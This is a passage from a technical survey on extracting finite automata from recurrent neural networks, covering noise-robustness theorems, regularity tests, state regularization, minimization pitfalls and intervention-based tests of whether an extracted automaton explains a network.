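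This last argument is weaker against networks that accept or reject strings. The output layer fixes which strings the network accepts, so neither that language nor its minimal DFA, if one exists, depends on the choice of partition. The growth of small differences is a more serious problem, but Kolen acknowledged that even this does not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network.

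### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal DFA. The theorem covers *robust* computation, meaning that the network must always answer correctly even if noise moves the hidden state by up to a fixed distance at every step. The hidden space then contains a separate region for each DFA state, and each region has some width in every direction.

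To see why noise matters so much, suppose it can move each hidden number by any amount up to η after every update.

1. Take two prefixes u and v from different Myhill–Nerode classes. Some continuation w gives a string in the language after one of them but not after the other.
2. Consider all the hidden states that the noisy network could be in after u, and all those it could be in after v. These two sets cannot overlap. From a shared hidden state, the network could give the same answer on w in both cases, and one of those answers would be wrong.
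3. Noise spreads each set over at least a small cube with sides of length 2η.
4. A bounded hidden space has room for only finitely many separate cubes of this size. The language therefore has finitely many classes, so it is regular.

Without noise, step 3 fails. Each set is then a single point, and a bounded space has room for infinitely many points.

The argument also limits the number of states, so robustness guarantees a finite machine, though not necessarily a small one. A network with d tanh units has room for at most (1 + 1/η)^d cubes. If η is 0.25, that limit is 25 for two units and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for 100.

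Casey's paper included a corollary like step 4, that noisy networks can carry out only finite-state computations, but its proof contained a mistake. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that Casey had assumed a bounded space can hold only finitely many separate regions of nonzero size. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, because they shrink and so infinitely many fit between 0 and 1. Maass and Orponen proved a more general form of the corollary, which allows the network to make errors as long as its probability of being right exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Casey repaired his own proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

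### Why the noise must be bounded

Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language, some network always answers correctly despite any noise below a certain size. The hand-made network is an example. Noise of up to 0.25 on each number at every step never changes its answers, because a number with an absolute value of at least 0.5 still has an absolute value of at least tanh(1) − 0.25 ≈ 0.51 after the next step.

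Gaussian noise is different because it is occasionally very large. Suppose it flips the sign of p once in 10,000 steps on average. The probability that the sign of p is still right after n steps is

½ + ½(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ

This is 99% after 100 steps but only 57% after 10,000. *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, by Maass and Sontag, proved that no network design can avoid this decline. Under Gaussian noise, a network can recognize a language only if the last few symbols of any long string determine whether it belongs. The network cannot even reliably recognize the strings that begin with 0. None of the seven Tomita languages meets this restriction.

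### How the objection and the theorem fit together

Casey's theorem allows the chaotic behavior that Kolen described, as long as it stays within the region for one automaton state. Suppose we give the hand-made network a third number r, which changes to 4r(1 − r) after every symbol and is not connected to the output. This rule, another of Kolen's examples, makes small differences in r grow quickly. The network still recognizes the even-even language perfectly, and the signs of p and q still mark out four regions.

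If a researcher divides this three-number space into small cells, many cells will lead to several others on the same symbol, as Kolen warned. But once every cell lies within one of the four regions, all of a cell's destinations on a given symbol belong to the same oracle state, so the extracted DFA minimizes to the oracle whichever destination is chosen. This agrees with Casey's result, as Blair and Pollack describe it, that a fine enough grid will recover the automaton from a network that robustly models it. Extraction can still fail if the cells are too coarse or if the clusters follow r instead of p and q.

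### Which trained networks meet the conditions

Few studies have tested whether networks meet the conditions. The networks that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained with noise are the most likely to meet them, because their hidden states returned to compact clusters after a disturbance. Merrill's simple network and GRU clearly do not, because a little noise reduced their accuracy at predicting aⁿbⁿc from almost perfect to about half. The argument may not apply to an LSTM, because its memory cell has no fixed upper limit and so has room for any number of separate regions.

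For most other networks in this literature, researchers have measured accuracy on a sample of strings without adding noise. This establishes neither condition, since the network may make errors on other strings and may rely on differences that noise would erase. Rounding errors are a poor substitute for noise. They are around 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers near 1, so even if they acted like random noise, the bound on the number of states would be enormous.

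Training can push a network towards the conditions. Ginn and colleagues added a penalty on the *spectral norm* of the recurrent weights, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector, and found that this made extraction more reliable. But too strong a penalty can make every update in a tanh network shrink all distances by at least a fixed factor. The influence of early symbols then fades, and the network can no longer track parity. The hand-made network avoids this by stretching distances near zero and shrinking them near ±0.96.

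### Testing whether the learned language is regular

A network can fit every training string from a regular language and still learn a language that is not regular. Blair and Pollack developed a test for this. They trained second-order networks with two hidden units on Tomita's published small sets of example strings. They then applied partition refinement, the procedure for minimizing a DFA, to the hidden space, starting with two groups, the reachable hidden states that the network accepts and those that it rejects. If the procedure stops, the final groups form a DFA that reproduces the network exactly, but it never stops if the language the network learned is not regular.

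A computer has to replace the continuous space with a grid, on which the procedure always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore ran it on two grids, one with 200 × 200 points and one with 500 × 500. A similar number of states on both suggests a regular language, while a large increase on the finer grid suggests a non-regular one. The table gives the size of the largest machine found on each grid.

| Tomita language | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | Oracle |
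|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, training strings just learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, training strings just learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The oracle sizes treat dead states as above. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes through the training data. For language 5, the count fell on the finer grid, so Blair and Pollack concluded that the network had learned a regular language, though this showed only at high resolution. The network's hidden states formed no obvious clusters. The machine for the learned language still has seven states after minimization, so that language differs from language 5 on at least some strings.

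The network for language 4 became regular between training passes 371 and 372. After pass 371, it classified every training string correctly, but the analysis on the finer grid produced machines with up to 2,564 states. After pass 372, the analysis produced the four-state oracle, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004.

These results are strong evidence that a network trained on a regular language does not necessarily learn one. They are weaker evidence about networks trained on plenty of data, because Blair and Pollack attributed the non-regular languages to the sparse training sets and suggested that fuller ones might prevent them. Their test is also very strict, since a network whose scattered errors follow no finite rule fails it even if it disagrees with the oracle on very few strings. The grid is practical only for tiny networks, since ten hidden units with 200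 points each would need about 10²³ grid points.

### Brackets without a finite oracle

The Dyck languages have no finite oracle, but we can still calculate how large a machine must be to handle a limited depth.

A DFA needs a separate state for every sequence of open brackets, so with two types of bracket, tracking up to m levels takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^m = 2^(m+1) − 1

states, plus a dead state, which makes 2^(m+1). *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) uses the same kind of automaton for k types of bracket, where the number of states grows in proportion to k^m.

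A string of 50 symbols can nest brackets 25 levels deep. There are 2²⁵ ways to open 25 brackets, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets, so any exact recognizer needs at least 2²⁵ states for these prefixes. Adding the shallower prefixes and the failed strings brings the total to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

In Dave and colleagues' study, clustering produced machines with fewer than 50 states for the Dyck languages. A machine of that size can track at most four levels of nesting, because four levels take 32 states and five take 64. Only about 3% of balanced strings of length 50 stay within four levels. If such a machine scores well on strings of this length, either the test strings are unusually shallow or the invalid ones have mistakes that are easy to spot.

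A network does not need a separate unit for each of these states. The same paper proves that a recurrent network can generate nested brackets using a number of hidden units proportional to m log k, and that no network with finite precision can do much better. With two bracket types, each additional level doubles the number of automaton states but adds only a constant number of units. A list of open brackets is therefore a far shorter description of such a network than a table of 67 million states. This also helps explain why clustering rarely works on networks trained on context-free languages.

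### Building the small machine into the network

Instead of looking for a few states after training, researchers can force the network to use them. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, add a step after each ordinary update. The network learns k vectors called *centroids*, s₁ to s_k, along with its weights. If the ordinary update produces the vector u, centroid i receives the weight

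αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ)

where τ is a *temperature* that controls how sharply the network chooses. The next hidden state is either one centroid drawn at random with these probabilities or the weighted average of all of them. If the best centroid's score u · sᵢ is 5 higher than another's, its weight is about 150 times as large at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as large at 0.5.

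Wang and Niepert prove that drawing one centroid turns the network into a probabilistic automaton with at most k states, and that the network becomes a DFA as τ approaches zero. Both results require the hidden state to hold all of the network's memory, as it does in a GRU but not in an LSTM.

They tested GRUs with 50 centroids on Tomita languages 1 to 4 and 7, the ones an ordinary GRU had learned perfectly within an hour. In all five cases they recovered the minimal DFA, and the network used only as many centroids as the oracle had states. They used weighted averages at a temperature of 1, so the theorem did not guarantee this result. They did not report results for languages 5 and 6, which require counting modulo two or three.

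In an ordinary network, a small state count is a finding about what training produced. State regularization limits the count by design. A network that must choose one of 50 centroids can have at most 50 states, so only the drop from 50 to the oracle's number is a finding. Success with a regularized network also does not show that an ordinary GRU represents the language in the same way.

The limit applies only to the part of the network that passes through the centroids. Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs on balanced parentheses nested up to five levels and tested them on strings nested 20 levels deep. With the larger training set, the ordinary LSTM misclassified 54.3% of these strings and the LSTM with centroids misclassified 54.0%. When they also let the gates read the memory cell, the error rate of the LSTM with centroids fell to 2.0%. The hidden state of this network switched between two centroids,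 one for accepting and one for rejecting, while the memory cell counted the open parentheses, so an automaton built from the hidden state alone would leave out the counting.

That experiment does not show how much the centroids contributed, because it did not include an LSTM without centroids whose gates could read the cell. A test on palindromes included this model, which had an error of 28.4% on strings of up to 100 symbols, compared with 10.5% for the version with centroids.

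Weighted averages can also carry more information than a choice of one centroid. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, compared the two on images of handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time. The error was 0.8% with averages, and 4.1% or 6.7% with two methods that approximate choosing a single centroid. One possible reason is that the network stored useful information in positions between centroids, whereas a finite machine has nothing between its states.

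### Practical checks

Several quick tests can show that a trained network does not behave as a small finite machine, but no finite set of tests can prove that it does so at every length.

One test is to measure the network's accuracy on strings of several lengths, all far longer than those used in training, and look for a decline. Strings that repeat one symbol are especially useful because a machine with k states must revisit a state within k steps, and its answers then follow a cycle of at most k steps. If the network's answers have a longer cycle, a machine that matches them needs more than k states. Repeating the tests at several stages of training also helps. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), a study of languages of infinite strings, describes one network whose validation accuracy began at 100% and then fell to 50%, and another whose accuracy kept swinging between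 the two. Most of the study's other networks generalized almost perfectly.

A noise test adds bounded random noise to the hidden state after every symbol, at several sizes, and measures accuracy at each string length. The noise is bounded because with Gaussian noise, even a network that matches the oracle perfectly will eventually fail. If accuracy at a fixed noise level falls as strings get longer, the network is not correcting the disturbances. The noise must be scaled to the typical distance between hidden states, because rescaling a ReLU network can make the same noise large or negligible.

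One check is to extract the automaton again with a finer partition, using a finer grid or more clusters, then minimize both machines and compare them. If they are equivalent, the result probably does not depend on the partition. A growing number of states is harder to interpret because it can come from unlimited counting, scattered errors, or a partition that was too coarse at first. The strings on which the two machines disagree can help distinguish these causes. With brackets, for example, a network that counts will mostly produce disagreements at depths that only the larger machine can track.

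## Judging whether a matching automaton explains the network

Even if a network passes all of these checks and minimizing its extracted automaton yields the oracle, we may still know little about how the network works. The match is compatible with several claims about the network, some much stronger than others.

### From the same answers to the same use

| Claim about the network | Evidence it needs |
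|---|---|
| It gives the oracle's answers | agreement on new strings of many lengths, including near misses |
| Its hidden states make the oracle's distinctions | a simple decoder that names every oracle state on new strings, including rare states |
| It moves between those states as the oracle does | correct moves from every point in a state's region, not only from points on the test strings |
| It uses those distinctions to produce its answers | edits to the part of the hidden state that carries a distinction, after which the answers change as the oracle predicts |

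If a decoder identifies the correct oracle state after every prefix, its transitional accuracy must be 100%. The claim about transitions therefore adds to the claim about states only for hidden states that the test strings never produce, such as those a little noise would create.

The unused second copy of the hand-made network separates the last claim from the others, because its states change correctly but the output layer does not read them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written descriptions of a network's internal states. It calls a description faithful if it correctly identifies the state's role in producing the output. A description can contain enough information to reconstruct the state and still be wrong about that role.

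### When the automaton beats the network

An extracted automaton sometimes classifies strings better than the network it came from. Wang and colleagues trained their second-order networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, extracted DFAs with k-means, and tested both on 100,000 strings of length 200. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Tomita language | Passes through the training data | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Extracted DFA, length 200 |
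|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 1.0 |

For language 3, the correct DFA was available after ten passes, when the network still failed on most long strings. For language 4, the network never learned to handle long strings, but its DFA handled them from the fortieth pass. For language 5, the network and its DFA both became correct at 800 passes.

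One reading is that the network had learned the rule but could not apply it reliably over many steps, and that the DFA captures the rule without the network's noise. A hidden vector can drift slightly within its cluster at each step, and after 200 steps the drift may carry it into the wrong cluster. The DFA replaces each vector with the name of its cluster, so drift cannot build up.

Alternatively, the DFA may describe the language rather than the network. If the DFA classifies every string correctly and the network classifies 60% of them correctly, the DFA mispredicts the network's output on the other 40%.

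Both readings can be true of the same DFA. K-means would probably not produce the correct rule for language 3 unless the hidden states already followed it over short stretches. The DFA therefore describes how the network behaves near the centers of its clusters, but leaves out the drift that causes the failures. Moving the hidden state to the center of its cluster after every symbol would test this directly. If the network's accuracy on long strings then rose to the DFA's, drift would explain the gap.

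Another experiment supports the first reading much less. Wang and colleagues trained networks with only nine hidden units on languages 3 and 4 until they made no errors on short test strings. The DFAs they extracted were wrong, with accuracies of 93% and 98% on the same strings. As the strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the DFAs made fewer, until the DFAs were more accurate than the networks.

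Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because long strings rarely belong to either language. About 21% of all strings of length 20 belong to language 4 (strings without aaa), compared with 1.7% at length 50 and about six in 100 million at length 200. A one-state DFA that rejects everything would therefore also become more accurate as strings get longer, so the improvement does not show that the wrong DFAs had captured the rule.

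### What minimization hides

Minimization turns a machine with hundreds of states into one that a reader can draw and compare with the oracle. It does this by discarding redundant states, which can be the best clue to how the network stores its memory. At least three quite different networks minimize to the same four-state oracle for the even-even language:

- The hand-made network stores the two parities separately, in the signs of p and q.
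- The construction with n + 1 neurons has a separate neuron for each of the four states.
- A network could count the a's modulo four and the b's modulo two, using eight states.

These networks would fail in different ways. If we fix p at zero in the hand-made network, it stops tracking the a's but still tracks whether the number of b's is even. If we switch off one neuron in the second network, it loses one of the four states and no longer tracks either parity. The minimal DFA is the same for both networks, so we cannot use it to predict this difference.

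In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that minimization could mislead. They studied recurrent networks that play Atari games and solve simple control tasks. As in earlier work by Koul and colleagues, they compressed each hidden state and each observation into a short code and built a machine from the codes. They then looked for *decision points*, states from which the next state depends on what the network observes.

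| Task | States (decision points) in original machine | States (decision points) after minimization | Decision points left after pruning the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 (0) | 19 (19) | 0 |
| Pong | 384 (2) | 4 (4) | 0 |
| Bowling | 630 (5) | 4 (3) | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102) | 30 (30) | 0 |
| CartPole | 8 (7) | 3 (3) | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 (195) | 41 (41) | 184 |

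The original machine for Boxing has no decision points, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves whatever happens on the screen. The minimized machine has 19 decision points and looks as if it reacts to the game at every step. The likely cause is the minimization algorithm, which allows for missing transitions. It can merge two states if no recorded observation shows a conflict between them, which is a weaker condition than Myhill–Nerode equivalence. The Boxing machine has almost as many distinct observations as states, so few pairs of states could conflict. The problem does not arise when there are two symbols and every state has a recorded transition for each, as in a complete DFA for a Tomita language.

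Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the unminimized machine and simplified only the diagram of it. For example, they replaced each run of states without a branch with a single arrow. In Pong, this left one decision point, from which the machine entered one of three loops. Which loop it entered depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

To test whether such choices mattered, they removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, they made it take the most common one instead. They kept each change that did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score.

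The network distinguished odd from even rounds in Pong, and this distinction affected its later moves but not its success. A claim that a network "uses" a distinction should therefore specify which outcome the distinction affects, such as individual moves or the score. The Atari result also depends on the games being deterministic, which allows a fixed sequence of moves to win. In Lunar Lander, which has random variation, most decision points survived. The machines from randomized Atari games had many states that rarely recurred between games, and Danesh and colleagues could not easily analyze them.

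### Explanations at the level of weights

An explanation based on the network's weights can show why its states stay distinct, whereas a DFA's states are distinct by definition. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) gives such an explanation for an Elman network that adds two binary numbers. The network reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the least significant, and must output each bit of the sum while remembering the carry. The reference machine for this task needs four states, one for each combination of output bit and carry.

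Two hidden units were enough. Anselmi trained the networks with a special loss function on as few as 16 additions, then simplified some of the trained weights. For these simplified weights, and for networks with three and four units built by hand, Anselmi proves in the same way as for the earlier hand-made network that the hidden states stay inside regions separated by a gap, so the network adds numbers of any length without error.

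The same proof shows that the weights can change slightly in any direction without breaking the adder, so infinitely many networks implement the same small machine. The weights also determine how much noise or rounding each network tolerates, which the machine's diagram doesn't show. But the proofs depend on finding and bounding regions in two to four dimensions, which is much harder in a hundred.

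For larger networks, researchers can sometimes explain one part of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch between hidden states at random. Certain "kick neurons" push the network from one cluster of hidden states to another, a change that a state diagram shows only as an arrow. Suppressing these neurons, or the noise that drives them, stopped the switching, while manipulating neurons outside this circuit did not.

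### Testing use by swapping parts of the hidden state

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for checking whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. Changing the network's internal state and then translating the new state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the original state and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives this condition as the standard for saying that a vector carries a concept.

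Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Swapping a recurrent network's whole hidden state measures only its ordinary accuracy. If we replace the hidden state after u with the one after v and then feed in w, the network does exactly what it would have done on the string vw. An informative swap has to replace only the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries the oracle state, or one component of the oracle state.

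The hand-made network passes such a test. After ab, its hidden state is (−0.959, −0.959), which represents OO. After a, it is (−0.964, 0.964), which represents OE. We copy only the second number, q, from the state after a into the state after ab, which gives (−0.959, 0.964). If q carries the parity of the b's, the network should behave as if it were in OE. When it reads another a, its hidden state becomes about (0.958, 0.959) and it accepts, as the oracle does from OE, whereas it would have rejected without the copied value.

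However, a single answer after a swap cannot identify the state, because OE, EO and OO all reject. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes this criticism more generally, arguing that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's output and ignores its variables and mechanisms. With a known oracle, we can repeat the swap with several continuations. For the even-even language, the continuations ε, a and b are enough to tell all four states apart.

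Swaps also need controls, because a large enough change to the hidden state can alter almost any output. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Agents usually took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when they started with the hidden state from a solved episode. The benefit remained when the researchers randomized every direction except those identified by a correlation analysis, but disappeared when they randomized only those directions.

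### Hidden automata with a known best score

Allchin combined decoding, intervention and a known automaton in one set of experiments. In each task, a reinforcement-learning agent, usually a GRU with 128 hidden units, helps choose the symbols fed to a hidden DFA. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it has control, and how much time is left, but never the DFA's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the DFA ends in an accepting state and 0 if not.

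Because the DFA is known, Allchin can calculate the best achievable average reward. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left under the best play, and let c be the probability of control. V(q, 0) is 1 if q accepts and 0 otherwise, and

V(q, r) = c · max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

In the parity task, the number of ones must be even at the end. An agent that controls the last step can always ensure this, and otherwise it succeeds half the time, so the best achievable reward is 3/4. Random play earns 1/2. Allchin divides each agent's reward by the best achievable reward, so random play scores 0.67.

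A linear decoder, or *state probe*, then tests whether the agent's network represents the state. GRUs trained separately, with the correct states as labels, reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The architecture therefore doesn't explain why an agent's network fails the probe.

With a weak training method, agents in the parity task scored 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe was at chance. Training five times as long changed neither the score nor the probe's accuracy on parity. On a task that required counting modulo three, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's accuracy above the majority share from 2 to 34 percentage points. A stronger training method worked better on both tasks but worked less well with larger counters.

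Rewards alone could not show whether an agent's network failed to represent the automaton's state or the agent failed to act well on it. In the task of ending with 1000, the probe beat the majority share by 62 points, so the network represented the state, but the agent acted poorly and scored only 0.41. On an automaton that checks product barcodes, the probe's margin was 3 points, so the agent's network did not represent the state in a form the probe could read.

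### Why most permutation automata failed the probe

Allchin found that many of the failures could be predicted from whether the DFA was a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol leads two different states to the same next state. The even-even oracle is a permutation automaton because a and b each swap its states in pairs, but the oracle for Tomita language 4 is not, because a single b returns it to the start state from any live state.

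Allchin tested 153 randomly generated automata, with five training runs each. An automaton failed the probe if its average recovery, which is accuracy corrected for the majority share, was below 0.5.

| Type of automaton | Number | Failed the state probe | State recovered, but score below 0.85 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

GRUs trained with labels could represent the states of these automata too. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained. One could also object that the test was unfair, because 33 of the automata were not minimal and the agent had no reason to learn redundant states. Allchin therefore merged states that always had the same best play and the same chance of success, but no automaton changed category.

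Allchin's proposed explanation is that random symbols hide the effect of early choices from the reward. In the parity task, one random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If later choices do not depend on the earlier ones or on the symbols that follow them, the learning signal for a choice with s steps still to come shrinks at least as fast as

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

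where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity, σ is zero, so with ten steps to come and c at 1/2, this factor is about 0.001. For a counter modulo five, σ is about 0.81 and the factor is 0.37. An agent that reacts to later symbols can escape the limit, so this is a possible cause of the failures and not a proof that learning is impossible.

An experiment on the modulo-five counter supports the idea that the agents lacked a good learning signal. At each step, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. The agents' score rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe's margin rose from 14 points to 38.

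Among all 106 automata that failed the probe, the median score was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. Success without a decodable state was therefore possible but rare, and the 86 failures should not be counted as 86 cases of an agent succeeding without the state. The comparison between the two groups is also a correlation across different automata, which can mislead. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how often a chosen transition occurred in the training data. In one experiment, the trend was the reverse of the one found by simply sampling data from many automata.

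### What happened when Allchin edited the activations

The interventional probe tests whether an agent uses the decoded state. Allchin shifted the hidden activations along the decoder's direction for a different state and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one the automaton predicts for that state. The control was a shift of the same size in a random direction.

| Agents | Edit along the decoded state | Random edit of the same size |
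|---|---|---|
| Seven agents trained with an extra task of predicting the true state | 0.32–0.68 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Five agents trained only on reward, for strings ending in 101 | 0.04–0.47 | 0.04–0.07 |

Each number is the share of edits that produced the predicted action. The first group clearly used the decoded state, although fewer than 70% of edits worked even for the best agent. In the second group, the state was easy to decode, but the edits worked no better than random ones for two of the five agents.

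Those two agents may ignore the state when they choose an action, or read it in a different form than the decoder does, as the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues did. So a failed edit is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use a state, although a successful edit is strong evidence that it does.

In a small trial with language models, Allchin also found that a decodable state did not guarantee competent behavior. A model with three billion parameters already represented the state of a modulo-seven counter before training on the task. In two training runs, its reward later collapsed below that of random play, but the state was still decodable.

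### Why the explanation may not be unique

A regular language has only one minimal DFA, but that does not mean a network that recognizes the language has only one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. For a network with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR, the parity of two bits, they tried only two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and each matched in several different places in the network.

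Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task if they may use any invertible function to translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. With a flexible enough translation, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

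The proof assumes that every input gives a different internal state, so that the translation can recover the whole input. In the hand-made network, ab and ba produce exactly the same vector, so no translation can recover which symbol came first. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that merges equivalent prefixes into one state, but it still covers one that keeps a trace of the whole string, even if a decoder finds the oracle's states in it. Evidence that prefixes merge, such as the falling state counts of van Rossem and Saxe, thus makes an automaton more convincing as an explanation.

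Sutter and colleagues discuss two other safeguards. One is to allow only linear translations, whose accuracy roughly tracked the network's real ability. This works only if the network stores its states linearly. The other is to test the translation on new kinds of input. The flexible translation failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. For automata, researchers could fit a translation on short strings and test it on much longer ones. Even then, high accuracy supports the match only for the input pairs tested and does not establish an exact abstraction, as *PLOT* (2026) notes.

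Interventions can still rule out some explanations that ordinary testing cannot. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs to read between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. A program could do this by counting the symbols read and the responses separately, and stopping when the two counts are equal. It could also keep a single count that goes up during reading and down during the response.

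The program with two counts and the program with one give the same answers. During the response, the first distinguishes 230 combinations, while the second distinguishes only the 21 values from 0 to 20. In Myhill and Nerode's terms, the second makes only the necessary distinctions. Grant and colleagues swapped parts of the recurrent networks' hidden states and found that the networks used a single count.

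The match ranged from very close to a complete failure, depending on the network and the task, and the count behaved partly like a continuous quantity. Grant and colleagues also point out that infinitely many programs would respond to these interventions in the same way, for instance one that adds 1 to the count and immediately subtracts it. They treat all such programs as a single explanation.

### The case for using the automaton

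Defenders of extraction can accept most of these objections. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control the network. A DFA has clear advantages by that standard.

A person can check a DFA's behavior on strings of every length, which no general test can do for the network itself. For example, to find out whether a DFA ever accepts an email address without an @ sign, we can run it alongside a two-state DFA that tracks whether an @ has appeared. The first DFA accepts such an address exactly when the two can reach a pair of states where the first accepts and no @ has appeared. The path to that pair gives an example.

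The DFA also predicts whether the network will accept each string, so anyone can test it by running the network. One wrong prediction is enough to show that the DFA doesn't match the network. If a prediction is right but differs from the oracle's answer, the network has misclassified that string. Query extraction found such an error with the address 25.net.

All of these benefits depend on the automaton agreeing with the network. An extracted DFA that reproduces the network's mistakes is therefore more useful for an audit than the oracle, even if it is larger and harder to read.

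A DFA is a poor guide to how a network will respond to changes such as removing units, rounding the weights or continuing training. Kolen's objection about small differences applies here too. Predicting these effects requires knowing where the network stores each distinction and how wide the margins between its states are.
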